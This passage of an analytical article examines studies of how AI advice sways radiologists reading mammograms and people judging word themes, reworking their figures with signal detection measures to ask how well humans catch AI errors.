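The figures also do not compare wrong advice with no advice. Right advice presumably helped the radiologists, so the 60-point gap for the inexperienced group reflects both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. Without an unaided first answer for each mammogram, researchers cannot calculate relative self-reliance or tell whether a radiologist who agreed with wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated and that its error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it gives only a poor estimate of how often this happens.

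The newer experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, in which some radiologists did record a first answer, used subtler errors, moving the AI's category by one step in 30% of 200 examinations. AuntMinnieEurope reports that heatmaps, which color the parts of the image that influenced the AI, reduced the share of these cases in which junior radiologists were swayed by the wrong advice from 41.7% to 20.0%. Senior radiologists with heatmaps were still swayed about one time in six. Some one-step errors matter much more than others. A woman whose category moves from 4 to 5 faces a biopsy either way, but a move from 4 to 3 (probably benign) could lead to a follow-up scan instead.

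The eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (*Radiology*, July 2026) scored readers on whether they recalled women with cancer and dismissed women without it, so a positive case was a woman with cancer. Because the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, the results also show how readers handled its errors. The table converts the median percentages from the previous section into numbers of women. Some are not whole numbers because they are medians for ten readers.

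| AI's error | Correct decisions without AI | Correct decisions with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the cancer (14 women) | 10 | 5.5 |
| Placed false prompts on a healthy woman (14 women) | 3 | 5.5 |
| Both, adding the medians (28 women) | 13 | 11 |

If a positive is defined as an error in the AI's output, readers with AI caught 39% of its errors, whether missed cancers or false prompts. A single score for error detection would not show that readers had become much worse at finding the cancers the AI missed and better at dismissing its false prompts. These changes do not cancel out in practice, because missing a cancer is usually worse than recalling a healthy woman.

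An evaluator judging how well the readers checked the AI would also need to know how often they rejected its output when it was right. The AI was right about 26 women with cancer and 6 without, but the abstract does not give the readers' results on these cases. An evaluator could use those results to check whether readers had simply become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. If they had, they would also have missed more of the 26 cancers that the AI had found. Hall reports that the researchers acknowledge the small number of cases in which the AI correctly found nothing as a limitation.

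The abstract also does not state whether readers had to mark the cancer itself to be counted as correct. AuntMinnie reports that readers marked the areas they found suspicious, so the researchers could have checked whether those marks matched the cancer. If any recall counted, some of the correct decisions in the table could be false-target recalls, and readers might have caught even fewer than 39% of the cancers the AI missed.

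### Similar accuracy, different response bias

In an experiment published in March 2026, Benk and Miller looked for effects of AI that accuracy would not reveal. They asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some sets contained words that suggested a theme that was not there. They randomly assigned people to work without AI or with one of four kinds of help. The AI's outputs were right 70% of the time.

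| Help from the AI | Change in c, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore the evidence, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d'. But people who received recommendations had a lower c, which means they were more willing to say that a theme was present. Task knowledge was associated with a higher d' but not with a difference in c. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a "hidden bias" by lowering the amount of evidence people require, and that expertise does not protect against it.

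Benk and Miller counted finding a theme as a hit, so the positive case was the presence of a theme. The lower criterion c therefore describes people's readiness to report a theme, not to accept the AI's advice. The experiment does not directly show how well people detected the AI's errors, although Benk and Miller use it to draw conclusions about human oversight.

The lower c could also arise if people copied the AI's answer on some sets and judged the rest exactly as before. People without AI were very reluctant to report themes, with a c of about 1.16. Suppose their d' was 1, which would mean they reported 25% of the themes that were present and 5% of those that were not. Suppose also that the AI reported 70% and 30%, which would make it right 70% of the time. If people copied the AI on one set in ten, their rates would rise to 30% and 7%. Their c would fall by 0.17, close to the 0.19 in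 the experiment, and their d' would fall by only 0.08, which could easily go unnoticed.

People who copied some of the AI's answers would need a different remedy from people who lowered their standard of evidence. The researchers could tell the two groups apart by comparing the same answers with the AI's advice. Copying would increase agreement with the AI whether or not it reported a theme. A lower standard would make people more likely to report a theme, even when the AI reported none.

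"Bias" may also be too harsh a word for the change. Even with recommendations, people had a c of about 0.8 to 1.0, so they still leaned toward saying there was no theme. If themes were present about half the time and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, moving toward a neutral c would be an improvement.

Participants who reported a theme also had to pick out the words that supported it. Benk and Miller do not state whether those words had to be right for the answer to count as a hit. If the words did not have to be right, someone who missed the real theme but saw a false one in other words would have received full credit, like a reader who recalls a woman with cancer because of the wrong lesion.
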